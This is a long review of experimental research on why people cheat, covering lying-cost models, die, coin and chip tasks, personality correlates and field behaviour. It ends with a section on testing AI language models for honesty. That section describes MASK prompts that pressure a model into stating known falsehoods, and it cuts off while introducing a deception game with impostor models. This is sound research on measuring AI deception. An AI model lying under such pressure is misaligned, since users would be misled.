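Abeler and colleagues propose a rule that weighs money against two psychological costs. In its simplest form, a person who sees the outcome ω and reports r gets a benefit of

r − c·[r ≠ ω] − θ·Λ(r).

The first term is the money the person earns from the report. The second is a fixed loss of utility, c, that applies only if the person lies. In the third, Λ(r) is the share of liars among everyone who makes report r, and θ is how much the person minds being taken for one of them. The third term lowers honest people's utility too, since someone who really rolled a six makes the same report as many liars.

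For a die that pays its face value, Abeler and colleagues set c at 3 for everyone and spread θ evenly across people from 0 to 12. Who lies depends on the share of liars at each number, and that share depends on who lies, so they solved for both together. The model predicts that about 37 percent of reported sixes are false, along with 15 percent of reported fives and none of the lower numbers. The predicted reports are close to the average in their meta-analysis.

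Nora, an invented participant with a θ of 5, rolls a die and is paid the number she reports in dollars. She rolls a one. Claiming a six would gain her $5, minus 3 for lying and 1.85 for looking suspicious, which leaves 0.15. Claiming a five would gain her $4, minus 3 for lying and 0.75 for looking suspicious, which leaves 0.25. She claims a five because it attracts less suspicion. If she had rolled a two or a three, no lie would have left her better off.

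So Nora can cheat on one roll and be honest on the next even though her θ hasn't changed. If everyone in the model rolled twice and each person's θ stayed the same, the two reports would correlate at only about 0.13, compared with 0.39 in the earlier example, where the cheaters claimed a six whatever they rolled.

### How the model fared in experiments

Abeler and colleagues tested whether people lie more when a false claim looks less suspicious. Each participant privately drew a chip worth £4 or £10 from an envelope of 50. In one group, 10 percent of the chips were worth £10, and in the other, 60 percent were. The researchers chose the group sizes so that about 131 people in each would draw a £4 chip. Only 80 people reported one in the group where £10 chips were rare, and only 43 did where they were common. This means that an estimated 39 percent of the people who drew £4 chips lied when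 £10 chips were rare, compared with 67 percent when they were common.

A fixed dislike of lying can't explain this difference, because the lie and the gain were the same in both groups. The concern about looking dishonest can explain it, because a claim of £10 is more believable when most chips are worth £10. The simple model predicts a larger effect than the one observed, with lying rates of about 24 and 60 percent in the solution where nobody lies to earn less.

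Another experiment tested whether people cheat more when they think cheating is common. One group of participants imagined that few others had reported £10, and a second group imagined that many had. On average, the first group then guessed that 41 percent of earlier participants had really reported £10, and the second group guessed 62 percent. When participants drew a chip themselves, 55 percent of the first group reported £10, compared with 49 percent of the second. Under a model of conformity, the share would have been about 21 points higher in the second group. The margin of error allows an increase of at most 5 points, so different beliefs about what others do are unlikely to be a major reason why a person cheats in one task and not in another.

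The model also fits the drop in over-reporting when a computer records the draw. Anyone who lies about a recorded draw is certain to look like a liar, so Nora would lose 3 + 5 = 8 by lying and gain only $5. In the model, 56 percent of people who roll a one lie when the roll is private, and 17 percent lie when it is recorded. The model doesn't explain why about 40 percent of the liars in the recorded draw claimed less than the maximum, since a smaller claim can't hide a lie that is already known. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggested that people want to see themselves as honest and also as not greedy, which might account for some of these smaller lies. But a wish to avoid looking greedy can't by itself explain why recording reduces over-reporting, because a large claim looks equally greedy whether or not the draw is recorded.

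Eleven models fitted the earlier studies, but only two of them also fitted the new experiments. Both assume that people want to be honest and to be seen as honest.

If people differ only in θ, they should rank in the same order in every task, and correlations would fall short of 1 only because of luck and unequal cheating rates. In the full model, people can differ in both costs, so their order can change between tasks. Suppose Ana would give up $4 to avoid lying but doesn't care how she looks, while Ben doesn't mind lying but would give up $10 to avoid being a known liar. With $5 at stake on a recorded draw, Ana lies and Ben doesn't. They switch when $3 is at stake on a private coin flip, where about 23 percent of claimed wins are false.

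Unless researchers measure both motives in each person, the same rule therefore fits almost any correlation between cheating in a private task and cheating in a recorded one. Schudy and colleagues developed a paid measure intended to do this, and they report that people differ systematically in the two motives.

### Victims, partners and pride

Nora's rule leaves out the other player. In the sender-receiver game, a successful lie costs the receiver money. Senders in Gneezy's original experiment lied less when the receiver stood to lose more, as Gneezy, Rockenbach and Serra Garcia note in a review of ways to measure lying. Sutter (2009), in *Deception Through Telling the Truth?!*, repeated the game in Germany with 285 pairs and found weaker support. When the receiver's loss rose from €1 to €10 and the sender's gain stayed at €1, the share of senders who lied fell from 44 to 35 percent, a difference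 that could be due to chance. When the sender's gain also rose to €10, 59 percent lied.

Concern for others can also increase cheating. In *The impact of lying aversion and prosociality on cheating* (Parra, 2022), online participants thought of one of five colors and then reported whether a random draw matched it. They lied more when a claimed match also earned money for a partner. In Parra's model, people lie if the money and the satisfaction of helping together outweigh their aversion to lying. A kind person might therefore cheat for a partner but be honest with a receiver, while someone who cares only about money would behave the same way in both tasks. If people differ mainly in kindness, the correlation between cheating in the two tasks could even be negative.

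Some people may exaggerate their score on the matrix task out of pride, because a high score suggests ability in a way that a high die roll doesn't. This is plausible but not established, though one experiment gives it weak support. In *Preferences for Truthfulness*, Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013) asked students to play a chief executive announcing earnings that fell short of what the market expected. Even when the false announcement paid no more than the true one, 18 percent chose it. They may have wanted to look successful, although some may have answered carelessly.

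If people cheat from several motives, cheating should correlate more strongly between tasks that share a motive than between tasks that don't. Cheating on the die roll and on the coin flip should predict each other better than either predicts cheating on the matrix task or in the message.

### Telling the truth in order to deceive

The message also doesn't reliably reveal a sender's intentions, because some senders tell the truth expecting not to be believed. Sutter found such senders in all three versions of the game.

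| What a successful lie does | Senders who lied | Senders who told the truth but expected disbelief | All senders who expected the option that favored them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sender gains €1, receiver loses €1 | 44% | 25% | 67% |
| Sender gains €1, receiver loses €10 | 35% | 28% | 61% |
| Sender gains €10, receiver loses €10 | 59% | 32% | 89% |

A sender who tells the truth while expecting disbelief may be trying to deceive the receiver, or may be telling the truth on principle. To find out which, Sutter had teams of two or three play as senders and videotaped their discussions. Of the 37 teams that sent the true message while expecting disbelief, 34 explicitly argued that it would earn them more because the receiver wouldn't believe it. This is strong evidence about teams but weaker evidence about individuals, who told outright lies about twice as often and may reason less about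 what the receiver will think.

Senders who tell the truth in order to deceive could hide much of the consistency in cheating across tasks. Suppose that everyone in Sutter's experiment who expected the receiver to choose the option that favored the sender was trying to deceive, and that exactly these people also cheat in a second task that measures cheating without error. An experimenter who counts only false messages as cheating would find a correlation between the two tasks of about 0.5 at the lowest stakes and about 0.25 at the highest.

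### One person in four tasks

We can imagine two versions of Nora doing all four tasks. The first follows the cost rule, and the second has several motives. The second Nora doesn't mind taking money from an experimenter, but she won't take it from another participant, and she likes to look clever.

| Task | Nora weighs lying against suspicion | Nora has several motives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Die roll: she rolls a one | Claims a five (4 − 3 − 0.75 = 0.25) | Claims a six, since no participant loses |
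| Coin flip for $5: she gets tails | Claims heads (5 − 3 − 1.15 = 0.85) | Claims heads |
| Matrix task at $1 a puzzle: she considers adding four | Honest, if she sees a 30 percent chance of looking like a liar (4 − 3 − 1.5 = −0.5) | Adds four, for the money and to look clever |
| Message: a lie gains her $5 and costs the receiver $5 | Honest, because the experimenter would know (5 − 3 − 5 = −3) | Honest, because the receiver would lose |

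Both versions of Nora lie about the die and the coin and send an honest message, so we can't tell from these tasks which version she is. The income task in Duch and colleagues' experiment has the same problem, because lies in that task were on record and also cost other participants money.

An experiment could separate fear of suspicion from concern for victims by giving the same people four versions of one draw, with the same odds and possible gain. The draw would be either private or recorded, and the money for a false claim would come from either the experimenter or another participant. People who fear suspicion would lie in both private versions, while people who care about victims would lie in both versions where the experimenter pays. If most people are mainly afraid of suspicion, cheating should correlate strongly between two private draws even when one has a victim. To test for pride,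 the experimenter could pay a flat fee for the matrix task, so that anyone who still overstated how many puzzles they solved would not be doing it for the money.

In the results available so far, average claims fall more when the draw is recorded than when the money comes from another participant, which suggests that the risk of exposure matters more than who loses the money. But a small average effect could come from a few people who care a great deal about victims, and they would weaken the correlation between tasks.

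### Are there fixed types?

Kartik and Hurkens, in *Would I Lie To You?*, argue that Gneezy's results fit a population in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the outcome of lying. *Deception and reciprocity* restates this as a moral cost of lying that is either zero or infinite. In private tasks with no victim, the same people would then cheat every time, whatever the stakes or the odds.

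The chip experiment is evidence against this, because changing only the odds changed how many people lied. Gibson and colleagues tested the idea on individuals by giving 261 students five choices each. Announcing the false earnings always paid 1.50 francs, and telling the truth paid between 0.30 and 1.50 francs.

| Cost of telling the truth (francs) | Share who told the truth |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 82% |
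| 0.30 | 52% |
| 0.60 | 31% |
| 0.90 | 23% |
| 1.20 | 21% |

If the students had been of two fixed types, one that always told the truth and one that lied whenever it paid, the share telling the truth would have stayed the same whenever honesty cost them money. Assuming nobody became more honest as honesty got more expensive, about 21 percent of the students told the truth at every price, 18 percent never did, and 61 percent switched. The students may have switched more readily because they could compare the five prices side by side. The amounts were also tiny, so some of the 21 percent might have lied for more money.

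This three-way split agrees with the finding, which Parra attributes to Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), that people weigh the psychological burden of lying against the incentive. It also resembles the wide spread of cheat rates that Barfort and colleagues found among Copenhagen students.

The correlation between tasks that a three-type model predicts depends on how the middle group, 61 percent of people, behaves. If a new random half of this group cheated in each task, the correlation would be about 0.39, all of it due to the people whose behavior never changes. If the middle group instead cheats in the more tempting tasks and not in the less tempting ones, the three types are just people with very low, moderate and very high costs of lying, and the model makes the same predictions as the cost rule.

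People in the middle differ in how they react to money. Gibson and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure how far the students treated truthfulness as a value they would not trade for other things. High scorers were more likely to tell the truth, and they were less affected when telling it meant giving up more money. Two people who behave alike when little money is involved could therefore behave differently when the stakes rise.

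### Lying, flipping again and not flipping at all

People may also differ in what kind of cheating they will accept. In *Cheaters, Liars, or Both?*, Pascual-Ezama, Prelec and colleagues (2020) asked people to flip a virtual coin or roll a virtual die on their own phones, using a suggested website or a similar one. The researchers secretly ran the suggested site and could match its records to what each person reported. The final samples had 178 people for the coin and 172 for the die, some in a laboratory and some on an online work platform.

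Leaving out the people who honestly got the best-paying result, the groups were:

| What people did | Coin, laboratory | Coin, online | Die, laboratory | Die, online |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported honestly | 41% | 37% | 64% | 57% |
| Flipped or rolled again until they got a result they liked | 17% | 7% | 14% | 8% |
| Flipped or rolled and then lied about the result | 23% | 7% | 16% | 12% |
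| Made up a result without flipping or rolling | 19% | 49% | 6% | 23% |

The table overstates how common it is to make up a result. It leaves out people who flipped and got lucky but keeps everyone who never flipped, since they couldn't get lucky. In the full online coin sample, 25 percent never flipped. The researchers also had to exclude people who might have used another website.

Some people keep flipping a coin until they win, even though nobody can see it and they could simply lie about the result. Pascual-Ezama and colleagues suggest that these people are protecting their opinion of themselves. Lying for $5 would show them that they are willing to lie for a small sum. If they flip again instead, they have only broken an instruction and can truthfully say that the coin came up white, the winning side.

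The sender-receiver game has no coin to flip again, so people who cheat in the coin task by reflipping may not cheat in this game. If everyone in the laboratory coin group who lied or never flipped would also send a false message, and those who flipped again would not, cheating in the two tasks would correlate at about 0.71 among people who did not win honestly on their first flip.

Pascual-Ezama and colleagues conclude that honesty is not a one-dimensional trait. Their profiles are good evidence that people cheat in different ways. But each person did only one task, so finding the same profiles with the coin and the die doesn't show that the same person would keep the same profile in both. People might also find flipping again less uncomfortable than lying. In that case, a single dimension of honesty could still explain who does what, and a larger reward would turn some of the people who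 flip again into liars.

### When one choice changes the next

All the explanations so far treat a person's choices in two tasks as separate decisions. Moral licensing, the self-licensing effect described earlier, links them.

*The Effect of Observing Multiple Private Information Outcomes* (Casal and Filippin, 2020) looked for this effect within a single report. Some participants drew one token from a bag in which every number from 10 to 60 was equally likely. Others drew one from a bag in which most numbers were near 35 and high ones were rare. A third group drew ten tokens numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the sum. The odds of each sum were the same as the odds of drawing that number from the second bag.

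People tended not to claim high numbers when high numbers were rare, which fits a concern about looking suspicious. But people who added up ten draws told more small lies than people who made one draw with the same odds. Casal and Filippin attribute this to licensing, the idea that being honest about most draws makes one small exaggeration feel acceptable. People who draw ten times also have ten chances to put back a low token and try again, which could produce the same small increases.

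The two effects roughly canceled out, so average cheating was similar for one evenly spread draw and for the sum of ten. But men did almost all the cheating in the evenly spread draw, while both men and women told small lies about the sum. If the same people did both tasks, their cheating in one could be only weakly correlated with their cheating in the other, even with similar averages.

People can also do the reverse of licensing and make up for a lie by doing something good. Gibson and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy, Imas and Madarász (2012) in which people who had lied in a sender-receiver game were more likely to give to charity afterward than people who had told the truth.

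People who cheat in one task may be honest in the next to make up for it, and people who were honest may reward themselves by cheating. Both effects lower the correlation between two tasks in the same session, and should weaken if the tasks are weeks apart. A wish to be consistent would raise the correlation, since a person who has just been honest would want to stay honest. We can't tell from the sign of the correlation which effect is present. Suppose the same 40 out of 100 people would cheat in either task if it were the only one. If a fifth of them switch to honesty in the second task, and a fifth of the other 60 switch to cheating, the correlation is still positive, at 0.59.

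Experimenters could find out by recording the first draw for a random half of the participants, which reduces lying, and then giving everyone the same private coin flip. If licensing occurs, people whose first draw was recorded should cheat more on the coin flip, because more of them have just been honest. If people want to be consistent, that group should cheat less. If each decision is separate, the two groups should cheat equally, provided that recording the draw doesn't make people suspicious of the coin flip.

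## Whether cheating in these tasks goes with personality scores and conduct elsewhere

If one disposition leads people to cheat in several tasks, it should also affect how they describe themselves and how they act elsewhere, such as when they ride a tram or are overpaid. Most studies find such links, but the links are weak.

### Honesty-Humility

Psychologists who study personality and cheating usually give people a questionnaire and a single chance to lie about a coin flip or die roll. Heck and colleagues reanalyzed the raw data from 16 such studies, with 5,002 reports from 4,855 people, 147 of whom did the task twice. Their average age was 41, so they were not mainly students.

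Luck would hide part of the link in a simple comparison of questionnaire scores with reported wins. Heck and colleagues correct for it with the earlier equation for reported wins, p + (1 − p)d, using each study's own chance of winning honestly for p. Instead of one d for the whole group, each person i has a probability of being dishonest, dᵢ, that depends on the questionnaire score:

log[dᵢ / (1 − dᵢ)] = a + b · score.

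The value of a can differ between studies, since some had more cheating than others, while b measures the link with personality.

The odds of being dishonest fell by almost half for each standard deviation increase in Honesty-Humility (an odds ratio of 0.53, with a 95 percent interval from 0.47 to 0.60). An estimated 38 percent of people one standard deviation below the average were dishonest, compared with 15 percent of those one standard deviation above it. If each person flipped a coin once, 69 percent of the low scorers and 57 percent of the high scorers would report a win. Without a correction for lucky wins, those reports would give an odds ratio of about 0.78 per standard deviation, which would make the link look much weaker.

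Some of the questionnaire items are close to questions about cheating itself, such as whether the person would steal a million dollars if there were no chance of getting caught. But modesty was related to cheating about as strongly (0.64) as fairness was (0.63), and fairness is the part of the scale that contains the stealing item. This comparison is rough because the questionnaire has only two or three items for each part.

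The link between personality scores and cheating was no weaker in the half of the studies that left at least two weeks between the questionnaire and the task, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because people try to act in line with answers they have just given. Allowing for age and sex hardly changed the link either. However, Heck, Thielmann, Moshagen or Hilbig co-wrote 13 of the 16 original studies, so other research groups have contributed little of this evidence.

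The link is firmly established, but it isn't much use for judging individuals. The estimated probability of being dishonest was below one half for 92 percent of participants, so a guess based on these estimates would label nearly everyone honest, although about a quarter of people were dishonest.

Honesty-Humility also explains little of the consistency between tasks. The estimates imply a correlation of about −0.26 between a person's score and being dishonest. If cheating in two tasks were related only through this score, the correlation between them would be about 0.07 (0.26 × 0.26), or about 0.09 after allowing for error in the questionnaire. The strong consistency that Thielmann and colleagues found over three occasions must therefore come mostly from other lasting differences between people, such as their views on whether an unearned bonus is acceptable.

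### Traits that add little

None of the five other traits in the HEXACO questionnaire had a noteworthy link with cheating in the reanalysis. Five of the studies also measured the Big Five, an older and more widely used set of personality traits. The odds ratios below show how the odds of being dishonest change with each standard deviation increase in a trait, so 1 means no link.

| Big Five trait | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio with Honesty-Humility and the other traits included |
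| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeableness | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Openness | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Extraversion | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| Neuroticism | 1.18 | 1.14 |

Agreeable people cheated less, but this link practically disappeared among people with the same level of Honesty-Humility. Openness was still weakly linked to cheating. Together, the five traits did not usefully improve the prediction of cheating beyond Honesty-Humility, and the data supported a model with Honesty-Humility alone 57 times more strongly than one that also included the five traits.

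Hilbig and colleagues tested traits that earlier studies had left out or measured with mixed results. They measured cheating twice, about five weeks apart, in 1,916 people. The "dark tetrad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism) were all related to cheating, but almost entirely through what they have in common, called the Dark Factor. They also tried six measures of Big Five Agreeableness, several of which were related to cheating. Adding Honesty-Humility to any of these measures improved the prediction of cheating, but adding any of them to Honesty-Humility did not.

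Self-control was unrelated to cheating for money, which counts against the idea that people cheat in these tasks because they can't resist an impulse. Scores on "lie scales", which psychologists use to catch people who describe themselves too favorably, were also unrelated to cheating.

### Lies that benefit others

Honesty-Humility covers both honesty and fair treatment of other people, which can conflict. A high scorer might refuse to lie for their own gain but lie to help someone in need. Klein and colleagues (2017) found tentative evidence for this in an experiment. Honesty-Humility correlated at −0.35 with lying when the liar got the money, but at only −0.16 when another participant did.

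Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating to benefit others?*, tested the idea on 775 people in Germany and 737 in the UK. The German participants chose heads or tails, tossed a coin twice in private and reported whether their side had come up both times. A "yes" earned €5, which went to the participant, another participant or a children's charity, depending on the group. An estimated 36 percent lied when the money went to themselves, and 31 percent in each of the other two groups.

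People who scored high in Honesty-Humility remained less likely to lie even when someone else got the money. Low scorers often lied even though they gained nothing, which Thielmann and colleagues interpret as a habit of lying. The researchers mention an exception from earlier research, in which high scorers tended to lie at their own expense to repay another person's trust.

These results make it less likely that the people who cheat least for themselves cheat most for a charity, as might happen if people differed mainly in how much they care about others. They don't show that the same people lie for both, because each German participant reported only one result, for one beneficiary.

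### What people admit about themselves

Questionnaires can also include direct questions about dishonest acts, but liars have a reason to lie in their answers, which would hide any link with cheating.

Zimerman, Shalvi and Bereby-Meyer (2014), in *Self-reported ethical risk taking tendencies predict actual dishonesty*, asked 376 Israeli students how likely they were to do things such as passing off someone else's work as their own. The students also predicted 20 coin tosses at home and reported how many predictions were right. Half of them could earn money for correct predictions. Payment for the rest depended on tosses that the researchers would make, so lying earned them nothing.

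Among students who could earn money by lying, those who admitted to more questionable behavior reported more correct predictions, with a correlation of about 0.25. The unpaid group showed no such correlation, which rules out the possibility that these students simply remember their results too favorably.

There is still reason for caution because the number of correct predictions in the paid group had a standard deviation of 2.23, almost the same as the 2.24 expected from honest reports of 20 fair tosses. Lasting differences between students in how much they cheat should have increased the spread, so there may have been few such differences to measure. Or some students may have made up their results and kept them too close to ten, which would have reduced the spread.

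*What Deters Crime?* (Mann, Garcia-Rada and colleagues, 2016) found a much weaker link in a larger sample. In China, Colombia, Germany, Portugal and the United States, 1,100 people did a die task with 20 rolls. Before each roll, they silently chose the top or the bottom of a virtual die. Afterward they reported their choice and earned about ten cents for each dot on the side they reported. Right after the task, they said how likely they were to commit seven minor offenses, including tax evasion, speeding and bribing a police officer.

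Across all five countries, the correlation between people's admitted likelihood of offending and their reporting the better-paying side was 0.08. It was 0.20 in Germany and 0.26 in the United States, mostly because of the students there, and was not statistically significant in the other three countries.

The link may be weak partly because people cheated little. They reported the better side on 56 to 60 percent of rolls, depending on the country, so they lied on only about 12 to 20 percent of the rolls where they had chosen the worse side. The offenses also differ in kind. Parking illegally doesn't require deceiving anyone, and how readily people admit to bribing the police probably depends on how common bribery is where they live.

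### Overpayments and fare dodgers

Personality scores rely on what people say about themselves, so several researchers have compared cheating tasks with what people do when they don't think they are being tested. In Potters and Stoop's *Do cheaters in the lab also cheat in the field?* (2016), people played a mind game and received their earnings by bank transfer. The researchers deliberately overpaid some of them, then sent an email that stated the correct amount and asked whether the money had arrived. People who had claimed more in the mind game were less likely to report the overpayment, with a correlation of 0.31.

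According to reading notes on the paper, the experiment had 102 participants, and the overpaid group was the 25 with the highest scores and the 25 with the lowest. Leaving out the middle half makes a correlation look stronger, because the remaining people's scores differ more than those of the full group. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.31 in this group would correspond to about 0.23 among all the participants. The margin of error around 0.31 is also wide, from about 0.03 to 0.54, because the group had only 50 people.

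Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2016), in *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, studied a more varied group. Their recruiters approached passengers without a monthly pass as they got off trams and buses in Lyon. The researchers offered to replace each participant's used ticket with a free day pass at the end, which gave everyone with a ticket a reason to show it. Of the 244 passengers they recruited, 102 had no valid ticket to show.

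The passengers privately rolled a die with three equally likely colors, worth €0, €3 and €5. Of those without a ticket, 64 percent reported the €5 color, compared with 46 percent of those with one. This is a correlation of about 0.18 between having no ticket and reporting the €5 color. Correcting for people who really rolled that color raises the correlation to about 0.29, assuming everyone who lied claimed it. The difference between the two groups remained when Dai and colleagues controlled for income, age, attitudes to risk and other characteristics.

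The same result looks less impressive when used to identify fare dodgers. Half of the 130 passengers who reported the top color had no ticket, compared with about a third of the other 114.

The passengers also played a game in which they decided whether to buy a ticket for an imaginary bus with no inspectors. The experimenters could see these choices. Passengers without a real ticket skipped 45 percent of the fares in the game, compared with 28 percent for ticket holders. Passengers' own reports of fare dodging predicted their choices in the game better than whether they had a real ticket. Those who said they sometimes traveled without paying skipped 50 percent of the fares, compared with 18 percent for those who said they never did.

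Thirty-three passengers had no ticket but said they always paid. In the private die roll, 64 percent of them reported the top color, the same share as among admitted fare dodgers. But they skipped only 23 percent of the fares in the bus game, compared with 55 percent for admitted fare dodgers. Dai and colleagues think these people care about their image and cheat less when someone could check. This fits earlier evidence that recording an outcome reduces lying. The group is small, however, and some people may have matched their questionnaire answers to their choices in the bus game, since both were about fares.

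Dai and colleagues also recruited 35 people who had just paid a fine for traveling without a ticket. Only 43 percent reported the top color, although they skipped about as many fares in the bus game as other passengers without a ticket. The fine may have reminded them of the rules for a while, or people who go to an office to pay a fine may be more honest than other fare dodgers. If the fine caused the difference, a recent experience can change how someone acts in a cheating task without changing whether they usually buy a ticket.

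The researchers gave the die task to students and overpaid 180 of them by €5. Of the 147 who kept the extra money, 71 percent had reported the top color, compared with 39 percent of the 33 who returned it. The correlation between reporting the top color and keeping the money is about 0.25, close to the adjusted figure for Potters and Stoop's experiment. Some of the students who kept the money may not have noticed the overpayment because they didn't count it.

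### Nurses, pupils, prisoners and online workers

In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2014) had 165 government nurses in India roll a die 42 times and report the results. Earlier researchers had used random checks over two years to record how often the nurses were absent. Nurses with above-median die scores were 7.1 percent more likely to be fraudulently absent. The two years of checks make this a better measure of conduct than a single tram ride. But almost all the nurses were women, and, as Dai and colleagues point out, the reward in the die task was candy.

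Hanna and Wang also gave the die task to 669 university students, and those who cheated were 6.3 percent more likely to want a government job. The students' choices in a sender-receiver game did not predict their job preferences. This is weak evidence that the two tasks measure different things, although wanting a government job is not itself dishonest. In Denmark, by contrast, Barfort and colleagues found that the more honest students were drawn to public service.

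Research in Switzerland has linked cheating on coin tosses to breaking rules in school and in prison. Cohn and Maréchal (2018), in *Laboratory Measure of Cheating Predicts School Misconduct*, found that pupils who cheated were more likely to disrupt lessons, miss homework and be absent. The study covered 162 pupils in eight classes, according to the University of Michigan's *‘Harmless’ cheating in the lab linked to misbehavior in real life*. Cohn, Maréchal and Noll (2015), in *Bad Boys*, gave a similar task to 182 inmates of a maximum-security prison and found that cheating was associated with breaking prison rules.

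In *Behavior in cheating paradigms is linked to overall approval rates of crowdworkers*, Schild, Lilleholt and Zettler (2021) used workers' approval rates from two online work platforms. An approval rate is the share of a worker's past work that clients accepted. In four studies with 5,183 people, groups with lower approval rates contained more cheaters, even among workers whose rates were high enough for most researchers to accept them as participants.

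Carelessness could explain some of this. Workers who click at random will claim a win half the time. In a task where honest people win a quarter of the time, they would appear to have a cheating rate of one third. Clients would presumably reject much of their work too.

### An experiment that found almost no link

An experiment at the University of Essex produced a different result with a task that shows which participants lied. The 249 participants had five seconds to pick a color in their heads from a list of 60. They then saw three short lists worth £1, £3 and £5 and reported whether their color was in one of them. None of the colors in the short lists had been in the original list, so every claim of a match was false. About 6 percent of participants seem to have suspected this. Fifty-nine percent lied, and two thirds of the liars chose the £5 list.

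A few days later, the participants claimed their earnings from the whole session on a form. They could write any amount from £5 to £26, and a hidden code let the researchers compare it with the true figure. Some people left the form in a locker and collected their cash there later, while others handed it to the experimenter.

Almost 19 percent of the locker group and 5 percent of the face-to-face group claimed too much. The correlation between lying about the colors and claiming too much was 0.04 in the locker group and 0.08 in the face-to-face group, and neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

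These participants had also played a standard mind game with a one in five chance of winning. Claiming a win in that game correlated at 0.16 with overclaiming in the locker group, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.07). With 123 people, the difference between 0.04 and 0.16 is well within the range of chance, so these results don't show that inferred cheating predicts conduct better than observed cheating does.

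### Why the results differ

The results conflict less than they seem to, because some studies report a correlation and others compare percentages between groups, which can make a weak link look strong. In Lyon, for example, a correlation of 0.18 and a difference between 64 and 46 percent describe the same data. The table puts the comparable results on one scale.

| Study | People | Conduct outside the task | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
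| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Potters and Stoop | 50 | Keeping an overpayment | 0.31 | 0.03 to 0.54 |
| Dai and colleagues, students | 180 | Keeping an overpayment | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.39 |
| Dai and colleagues, passengers | 244 | Having no valid ticket | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.30 |
| Essex, face to face | 103 | Claiming too much pay | 0.08 | −0.12 to 0.27 |
| Essex, lockers | 123 | Claiming too much pay | 0.04 | −0.14 to 0.22 |

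All of these intervals include a correlation of about 0.15. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the links they find. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so if the true correlation is 0.15, a significant result will usually be too high.

The acts also differ. Keeping an overpayment requires doing nothing, and more than 80 percent of the Lyon students kept theirs. The Essex participants had to write down a false amount and take money they hadn't earned, which few did. When 66 percent of a group lie in a task and only 19 percent overclaim, the correlation can't exceed about 0.35, even if all the overclaimers are among the liars. In the face-to-face group, where 54 percent lied and 5 percent overclaimed, the limit is about 0.21. That is inside the interval for the group, so the experiment could not have ruled out that everyone who overclaimed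 had also lied.

Some of the other conduct, such as a pupil disrupting a lesson in front of the teacher, breaks a rule without being dishonest. Gross and De Dreu (2020), in *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*, found that cheating is related to breaking rules even when no lie is involved. They told people to put 30 balls into a bucket that paid 5 cents per ball, although another bucket paid 10 cents. They gave no reason for the rule and didn't enforce it. People who had put more balls in the lower-paying bucket tended to report lower die rolls about a week later, with a correlation of −0.29 among 65 people.

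Cheating tasks may therefore measure respect for rules as much as honesty. If so, they should predict fare dodging and truancy better than they predict lies that break no explicit rule, such as a lie to a friend.

### What a weak link can predict

A weak correlation can be useful for comparing groups even if it is almost useless for judging one person. Suppose 50% of people cheat in a task and 50% break some rule elsewhere. The last column of the table below gives the chance that a group of 50 cheaters will contain more rule-breakers than a group of 50 people who didn't cheat.

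| Correlation | Cheaters who break the rule | Honest people who break the rule | Chance that the group of cheaters has more rule-breakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 52% | 48% | about 62% |
| 0.08 | 54% | 46% | about 76% |
| 0.18 | 59% | 41% | about 96% |
| 0.30 | 65% | 35% | over 99% |

At a correlation of 0.30, near the top of the range in these studies, guesses about someone's personality or conduct elsewhere based on their behavior in the task would be wrong about 35 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. At 0.08, the correlation with admitted offending in five countries, they would be wrong 46 times. A comparison of a few hundred cheaters with a few hundred honest people would still usually detect a link that weak.

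The comparison is valid only if the groups differ in their cheating and not in something else that affects their conduct elsewhere. For example, fare dodgers in Lyon had lower incomes than other passengers, so Dai and colleagues had to control for income before they could link fare dodging to dishonesty.

Hanna and Wang suggest that governments could improve recruitment by considering more than ability, as long as applicants can't easily game the measures. A die task would stop meeting that condition once applicants learned that high numbers could cost them the job. They would then have a reason to report low numbers, which the nurses did not have.

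## Correlating language models' scores on different honesty tests

Testers now give AI language models many different honesty tests. As with people on the cheating tasks, the question is whether a model that does badly on one test also does badly on the others. The title claim of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) can be true only if this is often the case.

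To find out whether the same language models are dishonest across different honesty tests, a researcher can treat each model as a person and each test as a cheating task, then correlate the models' scores. Results from 2025 and 2026 range from almost no relation to a strong one, partly because the tests measure different things under the name "honesty".

### How MASK tells a lie from a mistake

A false statement from a model may be an error, like a miscount in the matrix task. MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), a 2025 test with more than 1,500 examples, separates lies from errors by comparing what a model states in two settings. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the procedure: the tester first elicits what the model treats as true, then pressures it to state something else.

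Suppose a model says, in answer to a neutral question, that the Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon. The tester then tells it to act as a tour guide whose employer advertises that the wall is visible from there. If the model now tells a tourist that the wall is visible, the tester counts this as a lie, but would have counted it as a mistake if the model had also said so in answer to the neutral question.

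The prompts pressure the model in six ways. Some give it a reason to misstate a well-known fact, or supply a fact privately and encourage it to tell the user something different. Others test whether it sticks to an earlier falsehood, makes up statistics, continues a draft that contains falsehoods or writes disinformation on request. When the prompt supplies the fact, the tester already knows the truth, as in the sender-receiver game, so doesn't need to ask the neutral question.

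MASK's honesty score is the share of pressured prompts that the model answers truthfully. MASK therefore tests observed cheating, but the model earns no money by lying. A false answer often complies with the prompt, so a low score may partly reflect obedience.

### Honest answers and success as an impostor

Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, compared models' MASK scores with their success in a version of the deception game Among Us, played inside the video game Minecraft. Two of the eight players are secretly impostors, who try to kill the other six, the crewmates, without getting caught. The crewmates win by completing their tasks or by voting out both impostors. Impostors can pretend to work on tasks, and can invent alibis or accuse others when the players meet to vote.

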